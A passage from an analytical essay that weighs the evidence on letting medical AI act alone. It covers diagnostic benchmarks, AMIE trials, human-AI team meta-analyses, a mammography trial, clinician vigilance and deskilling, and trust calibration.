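The orchestrator was about as accurate as o3 alone at less than a third of the cost, so its main contribution was reducing the number of tests the model ordered. Alone, o3 spent more than twice as much per patient as the doctors did. For a real patient, some of the extra tests would also have meant needles, radiation or weeks of waiting.

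The doctors in Microsoft's study had a median of 12 years' experience but had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet, according to Medical Economics. In McDuff's study, search raised the share of cases in which doctors listed the right diagnosis in their top ten from about a third to 44%. This suggests that reference books would have helped Microsoft's doctors, though probably not enough to bring them near 80%.

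A bigger problem is that the doctors were generalists facing cases that a leading journal had published because they were hard. In practice, a generalist with such a patient would call a specialist. The study shows that o3 beats a generalist working without specialists at rare diseases, but a hospital deciding whether to let AI work alone needs to compare it with ordinary care, including referrals.

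The cases are also unrepresentative. Each has a diagnosis unusual enough to publish, which favours anyone who suspects the worst. In a primary care clinic, a man who has felt tired for a month may just be sleeping badly, and a good doctor may work that out without ordering a scan. A benchmark of unusual diseases can't measure how often an AI would pursue a rare disease in a patient who doesn't have one.

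### Consultations with actors

The essay's evidence on talking to patients comes largely from AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a conversational system built by Google. *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu et al., 2024) describes how the first version was trained partly on conversations with itself. The model played a patient with a given illness, a doctor who didn't know the diagnosis, and a critic who knew it and told the doctor how to improve. Each round of training produced 11,686 of these conversations, covering 5,230 conditions. They were meant to give AMIE practice with illnesses that rarely appear in recordings of real appointments.

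The researchers then tested AMIE the way medical schools examine students. Actors played patients in 149 scenarios, and each actor consulted both AMIE and one of 20 primary care doctors by text chat, in random order and without being told which was which. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. Specialists who read the conversations rated AMIE higher on 28 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 24 of 26. The *JAMA* essay cites figures from 159 scenarios, in which physicians rated AMIE favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the doctors.

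Text chat puts doctors at a disadvantage. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the format was unfamiliar to the doctors and doesn't represent usual practice. The doctors also couldn't see the patient or hear her hesitate, while a language model can easily produce long, considerate replies.

Google has since tested AMIE by live video, where doctors should be more comfortable than when typing. In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 91% of cases and the doctors' in 77%. This difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.039), so its size is uncertain, and it was smaller when each could name three possibilities. AMIE took a more complete history in about the same time, roughly nine minutes. The actors playing patients preferred AMIE for explaining their condition, but their ratings for empathy didn't differ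 significantly. These results show that typing wasn't the only reason AMIE had done well against doctors.

Actors who play patients in simulated consultations follow a script with a definite illness and consistent symptoms. They know what they are there to talk about and lose nothing if the advice is bad. Real patients are often harder to interview, so AMIE's first trial in a working clinic matters more than another simulation in which it beats doctors.

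### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment. It asked about their symptoms, then told them which diagnoses they might discuss with their doctor. The doctor received the transcript before the appointment.

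A different doctor watched every conversation live through screen sharing and could stop it if the patient seemed in danger or distress. None of the supervisors had to, but they spoke up three times: once to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE when it described a past operation as a future one. They also talked to each patient after the chat and corrected any errors, so no patient was left with only AMIE's advice.

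No stops in 100 conversations is encouraging, but it is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 3 in 100. At that rate, a busy practice holding thousands of these conversations a year could expect dozens that needed a doctor to step in. The patients were also easier than average, because clinic staff had already screened out emergencies and the study excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints, people whose main language wasn't English and anyone without a computer. Two more people had to leave the study partway through because they wanted to discuss a different problem from the one they had given when booking, which real patients often do but scripted actors wouldn't.

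Three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's output established the final diagnosis from the patients' records eight weeks later. Among the 98 patients who kept their appointments, AMIE's first suggestion matched the final diagnosis in 55 (56%). The final diagnosis was among its first three suggestions for 75% and in its full list of up to seven for 90%.

The 56% isn't enough to show a collapse from AMIE's scores with actors, as a reader commenting on Prasad's post suggests, because Brodeur and colleagues don't report how often the doctors' first diagnosis was right. Many urgent care complaints clear up before anyone identifies the exact cause, so a low score may be due to the cases as much as to the AI. Other doctors rated AMIE's diagnoses and the doctors' diagnoses without knowing which were which, and found no significant difference in quality.

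Even that comparison doesn't fully separate AMIE's performance from the doctors'. The doctors saw the patients later, could examine them and order tests, and usually had AMIE's transcript to read, while AMIE had only the chat. AMIE's equal rating is more impressive because it had less information, but if its suggestions helped the doctors, the study doesn't show how well the doctors would have done alone. Suggestions that doctors adopted could also have raised AMIE's score. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, which may have been what the doctor concluded after reading AMIE's list.

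The raters also compared the doctors' treatment plans with AMIE's, which neither patients nor doctors saw. They judged the plans similarly safe and appropriate but found the doctors' more practical and cost-effective. In Microsoft's experiment, o3 showed the same weakness, ordering far more tests than the doctors when nothing restrained it. A supervising doctor can cancel an unnecessary scan, but an autonomous system would need its own way of deciding that a test isn't worth doing.

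This version of AMIE ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which Google has also replaced. Newer models may diagnose better, but this study can't show how they would do without a supervisor, because a supervisor was present for every conversation.

### When the AI doesn't answer, or the patient doesn't ask

A study of virtual urgent care in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* included more real patients and directly compared doctors with software from K Health, an online care company. Patients answer about 25 questions in an app, and the software also uses their medical records. If its confidence is high enough, it recommends a diagnosis and treatment before the patient meets the doctor online. Experienced doctors rated the AI's advice as optimal or reasonable in 86% of cases, compared with 79% for the treating doctors' decisions.

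Shahriar's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* examines how the researchers selected the visits on which they compared the AI with doctors. They began with 733 visits for common complaints, such as coughs and urinary symptoms, and removed 94 with incomplete records. Of the remaining 639, they excluded 133 (21%) because the AI wasn't confident enough to recommend anything, and another 45 because a doctor hadn't handled them, leaving 461 for the comparison.

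The AI made no recommendation in 133 of the 639 visits, but the doctors had to treat every patient. The headline comparison therefore covers only the patients the AI advised, and nobody reported how the doctors did on the rest. If 86% of the AI's recommendations were good, it gave good advice in about 68% of all visits. That isn't a fair measure of its accuracy, since a deferral isn't a mistake. Deferring some cases is sensible, and a system that defers a fifth of its patients could still save doctors a great deal of work.

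The ratings are open to doubt. The raters knew which advice came from the AI, and eight of the study's authors worked for K Health. In 114 of the 199 visits where the doctor and the AI disagreed, the first two raters differed so much that a third had to join them. With that much disagreement over simple complaints, a seven-point advantage could easily come from the raters' preferences.

The study also provides little evidence about language models because, according to Brodeur and colleagues, K Health's software combined older kinds of machine learning with fixed rules. The researchers evaluated the software's advice after the visits, but the treating doctors could have read it beforehand, so their decisions weren't independent of the AI's.

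Many people already consult language models without going through a clinic. Bean and colleagues at Oxford studied lay people who asked chatbots about medical problems. The *JAMA* essay cites their work, but the commenter on Prasad's post argues that it supports the opposite conclusion, because the weakness was in passing information between the user and the model. A model may recognise a heart attack in a written case but miss one when a real user mentions only indigestion. Even if the model gives the right advice, the user may misread it or pick the least alarming of the possibilities it lists.

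Missing information is a more serious problem for an autonomous system than for one that helps a doctor. A doctor can notice that a patient is sweating and ask about chest pain. AMIE's designers tried to build in some of this follow-up by having it summarise what it had understood and ask the patient to correct it before it offered any diagnoses. The Boston trial suggests that such questioning can work with motivated patients at a computer. But a chatbot that waits for the user to volunteer the important facts could be far less reliable than its scores on written cases suggest.

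The same commenter objects more broadly that studies in which AI beats doctors depend on an expert who first assembled and checked the facts, whereas real medical records are full of old, uncorrected mistakes. This objection applies well to the journal cases but less well to AMIE, which collected its own information from real patients in Boston and made diagnoses that compared well with the doctors'. Doubt remains about patients who are confused, frightened or very ill, because the Boston study enrolled few, if any, of them.

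### Treatment over time

Managing a chronic disease involves a series of decisions, each depending on how the last one worked out. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025) tested AMIE over three simulated visits with each patient. Specialists rated its treatment recommendations as precise in 94% of first visits and about 90% of the next two, compared with 67% and 70% for primary care doctors. Its test recommendations were no more precise than the doctors' at the first visit but were more precise at both follow-ups.

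Precision is useful because a patient can't act on vague advice, but a plan can give an exact dose and still be wrong for the patient. The patients in this study were actors, so it couldn't measure how AMIE's changes to treatment would affect a real patient's health. If the study had included the woman with high blood pressure from the earlier example, raters would have been able to judge whether her new dose was clearly stated and followed guidelines, but not whether it made her faint.

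The essay's best evidence on treatment is a 2023 trial that randomly assigned patients with type 2 diabetes either to adjust their insulin with a voice-based AI or to have a doctor adjust it in the standard way. The AI group reached their optimal dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for the standard-care group, Medical Economics reports. Most of the standard-care group probably still hadn't reached it when the eight-week follow-up ended. The trial is stronger evidence than simulated cases because it involved real patients taking a drug that can kill in overdose.

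The voice assistant's result reflects how often the dose was adjusted more than the quality of the AI's judgment. A voice assistant can check in every day, while a doctor may see the patient once in several weeks. A nurse who phoned daily might have done as well, but at a much higher cost. Daily availability is an advantage, and it also makes autonomous blood pressure treatment attractive. But a system that is good at making frequent small changes to one drug may not be good at diagnosing patients.

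The trial also seems to have been very small. The commenter on Prasad's post criticises the essay for relying on a study with 16 patients in each arm, which is probably this one. A trial of that size can detect a large difference in speed, but it would almost certainly miss a rise in dangerously low blood sugar from, say, 1 patient in 100 to 3 in 100, the kind of harm that would matter most if thousands of people used the system without a doctor.

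### Does a better diagnosis mean a healthier patient?

Sumant Ranji, a physician who responded to the essay, accepts that AI may do well at the tasks researchers have measured but doubts that this makes patients better off. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, he draws on the history of attempts to improve hospital care. Those efforts have long used a scheme by Avedis Donabedian that separates the structure of care (such as staff and equipment), the process (what clinicians do) and the outcome (what happens to the patient). Hospitals measured processes because they were easier to count, then tried to raise their scores. Some of those processes improved outcomes, but others spread widely despite little evidence that they helped anyone.

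Most of the studies behind the essay measured processes, such as asking the right questions, choosing the right tests and following guidelines. As an example of how this can mislead, Ranji cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, published in *Nature Medicine*. Giving clinicians a language model to support their decisions improved how they documented diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't change the rate of treatment failure, the trial's main clinical outcome.

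The trial gives strong reason not to assume that better notes lead to healthier patients. It is weaker evidence against autonomous AI, because the clinicians still made the decisions. They may have ignored good advice from the model, or they may already have been treating most patients well enough. The drugs and tests patients needed may also have been unavailable, in which case better advice would have made no difference. Emanuel and his co-authors could say that the trial tested exactly the combination of human and AI that they expect to fall short, but they can't claim it as support because no patients received care from the AI alone.

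They also answer Ranji's general point by arguing that some processes are so closely tied to outcomes that it would be odd to doubt the connection. A patient with a ruptured appendix has little chance of the right operation until someone suspects appendicitis, so if an AI makes that diagnosis more often than doctors do, more patients should survive. This argument works for serious diseases that doctors often miss and can treat effectively, but it is much less persuasive for a cough that would have gone away anyway or a rare disease with no treatment. An AI that diagnoses more of everything might also lead to more unnecessary treatment, and that wouldn't show up in its average accuracy.

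A second reply is that doctors rarely have to meet the standard Ranji sets. Emanuel told Southwick that nobody has a good measure of how often doctors get a diagnosis wrong, and he wants studies to find out. He has a point that AI should be compared with real doctors, who make mistakes. But without a reliable error rate for doctors in ordinary practice, he can't show that AI already makes fewer errors.

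Emanuel blames the lack of real-world trials on the rules. Regulators have no settled way to approve autonomous AI, nobody knows who would be liable for its mistakes, and insurers have no way to pay for it, so clinics have little reason to test it. These obstacles probably explain some of the gap, but they don't prevent all useful research. The Boston team ran its study under existing rules by having a doctor watch. Researchers could use the same arrangement in a larger randomised trial, letting the AI's plan take effect unless the supervisor saw a danger, and then count how many patients in each group recovered, came back or were admitted to hospital.

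## Does a clinician who checks the AI make care safer?

A clinician who reviews an AI's output can correct its mistakes but can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one, so the review could make care either safer or less safe. Emanuel and his co-authors expect it to make care less safe once the AI is better than the doctor.

### When checking helps

Suppose that every output is either right or wrong. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *w* the chance that the clinician overturns a correct output, and *c* the chance that she repairs a wrong one. The final answer is right if the AI was right and she left its output alone, or if the AI was wrong and she fixed it:

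team accuracy = *a*(1 − *w*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Without her, accuracy would be *a*. Checking therefore helps only if the errors she repairs, (1 − *a*)*c*, outnumber the errors she introduces, *aw*.

If software makes 1,000 dose decisions for patients with high blood pressure and is 80% accurate, a doctor who overturns 5% of its correct decisions spoils 40 of the 800. She must then fix more than 40 of the 200 wrong ones, or 20%, to reduce the total number of errors. If the software is 95% accurate, she spoils about 48 of 950 correct decisions and has only 50 wrong ones to fix, so she must fix more than 95% of them. Her task is harder even though her skill hasn't changed, because more accurate software leaves her more correct decisions to spoil and fewer wrong ones to fix.

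The table shows how quickly the requirement rises when *w* is 5%. The last column applies if each error the clinician corrects would have done ten times as much harm as each one she introduces.

| AI's accuracy | AI errors per 1,000 cases | Correct outputs she spoils | Share of errors she must repair | Share if those errors are ten times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 200 | 40 | 20% | 2% |
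| 90% | 100 | 45 | 45% | 4.5% |
| 95% | 50 | 47.5 | 95% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 10 | 49.5 | Impossible | 49.5% |

Once the AI is more than about 95.2% accurate, a clinician who overturns 5% of its correct outputs lowers average accuracy even if she corrects every mistake. If she overturned only 1% of correct outputs, she would need to correct just 19% of the errors made by a 95% accurate AI to break even. But a clinician who overrides the AI only when she is certain will probably also let more of its mistakes through.

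A clinician's *c* can also be much lower than her accuracy when she works alone, because the cases the AI gets wrong may also be hard for her. She is most useful when she has information the software lacks. If a patient tells his doctor that he has been fainting, she can correct a dose that the software based on blood pressure readings alone. A radiologist who has only the image the AI analyzed has to see something in it that the AI missed.

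### Rare but serious errors

The last column of the table matters because medical errors differ greatly in how much harm they do. Suppose the doctor's wrong overrides mostly leave patients on a slightly low dose for another month, while the software's errors include dangerous doses for people with kidney disease. Even if she repairs half the software's errors, her wrong overrides lower accuracy from 95% to about 92.8%. But if a software error counts as ten times as harmful as a wrong override, her checks reduce total harm by about 40%. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would stop her checks and increase the harm to its patients.

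The factor of ten is only an illustration, and the true ratio could go the other way. A doctor who overrules a correct instruction to send a patient to hospital may introduce a far worse error than any she corrects. In chest radiography, however, the Danish study of automatic reporting found that the AI's mistakes were on average more serious than the radiologists', which is some evidence for weighting the AI's errors more heavily. Judging whether a check is worthwhile requires counting the two kinds of error separately and estimating how much harm each does.

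### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, the paper expressed each difference in performance in standard deviations, as Hedges' *g*. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

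People working with AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54).

One set of experiments in the analysis used the same design for different tasks, and the AI was 73% accurate at both spotting fake hotel reviews and classifying birds. People correctly judged 55% of the reviews alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. They correctly classified 81% of the birds alone and 90% with the AI's help. The formula implies that people overturned at least 5% of the AI's correct answers about reviews and corrected at least 63% of its mistakes about birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at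 judging when to trust the AI. If so, a doctor's check is least useful at the tasks where the AI most outperforms the doctor.

These results may carry over only partly to medicine. At least 20 of the experiments were medical, according to Medical Economics, but others tested students or people recruited online, who had far less at stake than a doctor has. Most of the experiments scored overall accuracy, so they couldn't show whether people prevented the worst errors. Vaccaro and colleagues say it may be worth keeping a human for that purpose even when the AI is more accurate and cheaper. The comparison with "the better of the two" is also demanding, because the researchers could see afterwards whether the human or the AI had done better, while a hospital has to know in advance which will do better for its own patients.

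All of these experiments came before the current language models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis in October 2026 with 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them new. People again did better with AI than without it (*g* = 0.53), but the combination again did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, since few researchers had tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers made only small checks. Even so, the two analyses agree and share almost no studies, so the original finding is unlikely to be specific to older software.

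This result could still be a quirk of how researchers run experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. A typical study gave people about 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 had conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. In those conditions, the person and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.12). In the other conditions, they tended to do slightly worse (*g* = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero.

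The contrast was sharper when the AI explained its answers. Explanations were associated with worse results when people got no feedback (*g* = −0.31) and tended to be associated with better ones when they did (*g* = 0.30). No study randomly assigned people to receive feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain this. But it is plausible that feedback helps, since people can't learn when to distrust an AI without finding out when it was wrong.

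Doctors may learn more than these participants because they work with the same software for months, or less because medical feedback is often slow or missing. A radiologist who overrules the AI and clears a mammogram may hear nothing for two years, and a doctor who lowers a dose rarely finds out what the higher one would have done. If Berger and colleagues are right, hospitals could make checking more useful by regularly showing clinicians how their overrides turned out.

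According to Medical Economics, a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone, and no better than whichever of the two did better alone. This finding is weaker than the *JAMA* essay's claim that a doctor in the loop is likely to worsen the AI's performance. If teams match the AI, the doctor adds cost and delay but doesn't make the average answer worse, and she may still prevent a few disasters that don't show up in the average.

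A more favourable review, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, covered 140 studies published up to October 2025 and found that most reported benefits from human–AI teams. This is compatible with the less favourable result, because a team may do better than doctors without AI but no better than the AI alone. The review also found that researchers usually measured short-term performance at a task and seldom measured what happened to patients.

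### Doctors with a chatbot

A 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues is among the most cited evidence that doctors waste good AI advice. Doctors worked through written cases based on real patients, either with GPT-4 or with only conventional resources such as medical websites. Those with only conventional resources had a median score of 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Doctors using GPT-4 scored 76%, according to the medical reference service epocrates, and this wasn't a significant improvement over conventional resources.

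Graders used a 19-point scale that gave credit for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps, so the scores aren't percentages of correct diagnoses. A language model that writes a full answer to every part may do well on such a scale without being much better at recognising the disease. The trial also didn't test how a doctor would check an autonomous system, by approving or rejecting a finished recommendation. The doctors in the trial had to decide what to ask a chatbot, and about a third had never used generative AI before.

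Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested whether a better way of combining doctors and AI would help. They used the same cases and scoring with 70 American doctors and a version of GPT-4 instructed to work with them. One group of doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the other saw it afterwards. In both groups, the AI could then set out where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis.

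| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, then saw the AI's analysis | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both groups did significantly better than doctors without AI. The earlier failure was therefore probably due in part to how the doctors used the chatbot, although the doctors in the second trial also had more experience with AI. Neither group differed significantly from the AI alone, but the AI's score came from only 30 responses, so the trial can't rule out a modest difference in either direction.

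Doctors in the group that answered first used the AI as a check on their own answers. After they saw its analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, or 8% of the total. Everett and colleagues also found fewer very low scores among doctors who used the AI, which is encouraging if the worst answers are the ones that harm patients. A hospital could get this benefit without letting the AI act on its own, but it would still need a doctor for every patient.

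The check worked less well than it might have because the AI's opinion wasn't independent of the doctor's. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had already seen the doctor's answers, but only 3% of the time when it hadn't. The AI had instructions to ignore those answers but seems to have been influenced by them anyway. Agreement is much less reassuring if one has copied the other, so a hospital that wants an independent second opinion should collect both answers before showing either.

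The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research in which combining independent opinions from several people and several AIs gave the most reliable diagnoses, because people and AI tend to make different mistakes. This is good evidence that human judgment adds information the AI lacks, but weaker evidence for the usual safeguard, in which one busy doctor sees the AI's answer and decides whether to accept it. The research used written cases, and few clinics could afford a panel of doctors for each patient.

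Doctors can also improve text that an AI has drafted. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, health professionals rated explanations about end-of-life care in an intensive care unit. About 85% of the AI drafts that physicians had revised scored at least 4, compared with 65% of the explanations that physicians wrote alone and 53% of the AI's unrevised drafts. The study took place at one centre and used invented scenarios. Its result fits the 2024 meta-analysis, in which combinations of people and AI did better at creating things than at choosing between options. A doctor editing a letter can keep the good sentences and rewrite the bad ones, which isn't possible when a doctor wrongly rejects a correct diagnosis.

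### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

In a larger experiment, Agarwal, Rajpurkar and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to interpret chest X-rays with and without help from an AI. Rajpurkar described the experiment in a lecture summarised in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. The AI was better than 78% of the radiologists at ranking abnormal X-rays above normal ones, and its probability estimates were closer to the truth than those of 90%. Yet AI assistance didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy on average.

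The researchers attributed this to "automation neglect", meaning that the radiologists gave the AI's output less weight than it deserved, so their *w* in the formula was too high. The AI's predictions helped most when they were confident and the radiologist was unsure, but uncertain predictions made the radiologists perform worse. Showing every prediction to every radiologist mixed the helpful cases with the harmful ones, so the average effect was near zero.

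A later analysis in *Nature Medicine*, which AXIS Imaging News describes, found that AI helped some radiologists and interfered with the performance of others. A hospital therefore can't assume that *w* and *c* from a published study apply to its own staff. Whether a second look improves the software's results might depend on which radiologist gives it.

This experiment tested how well images were interpreted and didn't track whether patients were harmed. In the *JAMA* essay, according to epocrates, Emanuel and his co-authors treat radiology as the one field where doctors and AI work best together, because AI alone hasn't reliably beaten doctors there. In this experiment, however, the AI beat most of the radiologists, and working together brought no average gain. One experiment can't settle which result is typical, but "radiology" is probably too broad a category, since software that excels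 at chest X-rays may do badly at other scans.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best evidence that clinicians and AI can work well together comes from breast screening. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. According to Lund University, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. It also marked suspicious areas for them.

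Earlier results showed that screening detected 29% more cancers in the AI group and that radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some might never have caused trouble. The final results therefore concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. A fall in these would suggest that screening had caught cancers that would otherwise have caused trouble.

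Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported the following:

| Outcome | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the researchers' caution that the trial wasn't large enough to show that AI was superior on this measure. The gain in sensitivity was statistically significant, and it held for invasive cancers but not for cancers still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, which makes it less likely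 that the AI was mainly finding harmless disease.

MASAI is strong evidence that AI can improve screening by radiologists, because it followed a very large number of women for two years. It didn't directly test whether radiologists made the AI safer, since no group of women had their mammograms read by the AI alone. Without radiologists, the AI might have done worse or nearly as well.

The trial also removed human checks. A 44% cut in reading implies that only one radiologist, instead of two, read most of the mammograms in the AI group. Screening didn't get detectably worse when the AI's risk score replaced one of the two readers for those women. That gives some support to both sides, because radiologists can work well with AI and a health service can drop some human checks if it chooses the right ones. The result doesn't show that a health service could also drop the remaining radiologist.

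### Can doctors stay alert?

The formula assumes the clinician's ability to catch errors is fixed, but it may fall as the AI gets better. If a doctor approves 100 prescription renewals a day and the software is 95% accurate, she sees about five errors a day. If it is 99.5% accurate, she sees one every two days, among 199 requests that were fine. It is hard to keep checking each request carefully when doing so almost never changes the outcome.

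In *The Limits of Clinician Vigilance as an AI Safety Bulwark* (2024), Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter argued that health systems shouldn't count on clinicians' alertness to protect patients from AI errors. The problem gets worse as the AI becomes more accurate, because the clinician has to catch a larger share of its errors but gets less practice at catching them.

A doctor who has stopped checking the software's recommendations does little direct harm. Both her *w* and her *c* are close to zero, so the patient gets almost exactly what the software recommended. But the clinic is paying for a safeguard that doesn't exist, and the patient may believe that a doctor has thought about her prescription. Such a system is close to autonomous, even though it officially has a human in the loop.

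A doctor who approves 99.5% of requests may be catching every error or may not be checking carefully, and the approval rate can't show which. The hospital could test her by slipping known errors into her queue and counting how many she catches, much as airport security services insert images of weapons among the X-rays of bags. This would also give her some practice and quick feedback. The hospital would need to make sure that none of the planted errors could reach a patient.

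### Losing the skill to check

A clinician can check an AI only if she can still do the task herself. The main evidence that this ability may fade comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel while software marks possible polyps on the screen. These include adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The software improves results while it is running. Hall's *Meta-Analysis Examines Impact of AI in Radiology for Cancer Detection* reports a review of 39 randomised trials in which doctors found 22% more adenomas with AI, though it had no significant effect on the detection of advanced ones.

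Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their centres started using it. The doctors detected adenomas in a smaller share of patients afterwards. One explanation is deskilling, meaning that the doctors had come to rely on the software to point out polyps and had stopped searching as carefully themselves.

The study was observational, so other changes at the centres could explain some of the drop. The patients who had colonoscopies without AI may have differed between the two periods, or the doctors may have been busier. The study also covered only one visual skill, and doctors might not lose the ability to interpret a patient's story in the same way. Still, the finding is worrying because these doctors were fully in charge of every examination, so a clinician who supervises an AI can evidently still lose her skills.

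Deskilling may matter less if the AI works well without the doctor, but somebody competent still has to take over when the software breaks down or defers a case. Full autonomy could make deskilling worse, since clinicians would get no practice on the cases the software handles. A hospital that wanted to keep its doctors as a fallback might have to make them do some of the work without AI, even if they were slower and a little less accurate.

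### Dividing the cases

If checking everything works poorly, clinicians and AI could handle different cases, as Rajpurkar and Topol have proposed. In the version Rajpurkar described in his lecture, the AI reads the cases it is confident about and clinicians handle the rest. Clinicians see the AI's opinion only when they are unsure, because that is when it helped in the radiology experiment.

Suppose an AI is 95% accurate overall, so it makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. It is confident about 700 cases and makes only 7 errors there. The other 43 errors are among the 300 cases where it is less confident. If a doctor takes over those 300 and is right 90% of the time, she makes 30 errors, and the total falls from 50 to 37. If she is right only 80% of the time, she makes 60 errors and the total rises to 67. Splitting the cases this way therefore reduces errors only if she is right about more than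 about 86% of those 300, which may be difficult if they are hard for doctors too.

On the same numbers, she should usually leave the other 700 alone. If she checked them and overturned 5% of the correct outputs, she would introduce about 35 errors and repair at most 7. But if those 7 errors are harmful enough to warrant the tenfold weighting, catching half of them would roughly offset the errors she introduced, and catching more would make checking worthwhile.

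ChestLink and Vara's mammography software already divide cases this way. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary from Northwestern University, argues for AI "teammates" and against AI doctors. It accepts autonomous reporting of normal X-rays because the task is simple, common and low-risk, but rejects autonomy for complex diagnoses and treatment decisions. On that view, the disagreement is partly about which cases AI should handle alone.

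There is little direct evidence for dividing the work between people and AI. Only 3 of the 106 experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned them separate parts of the task in advance. In those experiments, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In the 2026 update, division of labour was associated with better results, but Vaccaro and colleagues call this analysis exploratory and say only controlled experiments could show whether the division caused the improvement.

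Handovers can also go wrong. *Beyond autonomy* cites a Stanford experiment in which researchers built a diagnostic system from the best AI agent for each step. It was right in 67.7% of cases, while a system of weaker agents that worked together better was right in 77.4%. The commentary uses this to argue against autonomous AI, but the lesson applies equally when a doctor and an AI pass patients between them. If the AI sends the doctor a hard case with a poor summary, she may do worse than if she had seen the patient from the start.

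Dividing cases between the AI and doctors depends above all on the AI identifying which cases are hard. In the example, the division works because the AI is correct in 99% of the 700 cases it is confident about, which leaves 7 errors. If a clinic's patients differed from those in the tests and its accuracy fell to 95%, the AI would make 35 errors, and no doctor would review any of those cases.

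## Do clinicians and patients trust AI as much as it deserves?

Neither doctors nor patients seem to match their trust in AI closely to its reliability. In experiments, doctors often follow AI advice that researchers have deliberately made wrong, but they also reject a fair amount of correct advice. Members of the public rate medical advice lower when they believe an AI wrote it, but they rate inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers when they don't know who wrote them. Most of this evidence comes from written cases and simulated tools, so it is better evidence that people misplace their trust than of how often they do so in real clinics.

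### Two doctors who follow the AI equally often

Researchers can ask people how much they trust a system, watch what they do with its output, or record physical signs such as eye movements. To measure calibration, they need to know whether the AI was right in each case and whether the person followed it. Over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that people followed, and under-reliance is the share of correct outputs that they rejected.

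Suppose two doctors each review the same 100 dose recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong.

| | Dr Adams | Dr Brown |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 76 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 4 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| All recommendations followed | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Under-reliance | 5% | 20% |
| Over-reliance | 20% | 80% |

Both doctors follow the software 80% of the time, and it is right 80% of the time, so on average both seem to trust it as much as they should. But Dr Brown follows 80% of the right recommendations and 80% of the wrong ones, so she would have done as well by rejecting 20 recommendations at random. She needs a way to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, because trusting the software more would make her follow more of its errors, and trusting it less would make her reject more good advice.

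A hospital's records usually contain only the data for the third row of this table. The software logs each approval and override, but nobody knows which recommendations were right until later, if ever. Researchers get around this by planting errors in the advice.

Researchers also need to know what people would have decided without the AI. A doctor who accepts an AI's wrong diagnosis might have made the same mistake alone, in which case the AI didn't cause it. Several of the best-known experiments lack this comparison, so they probably overstate how much of the error came from relying on the AI.

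### Planted errors

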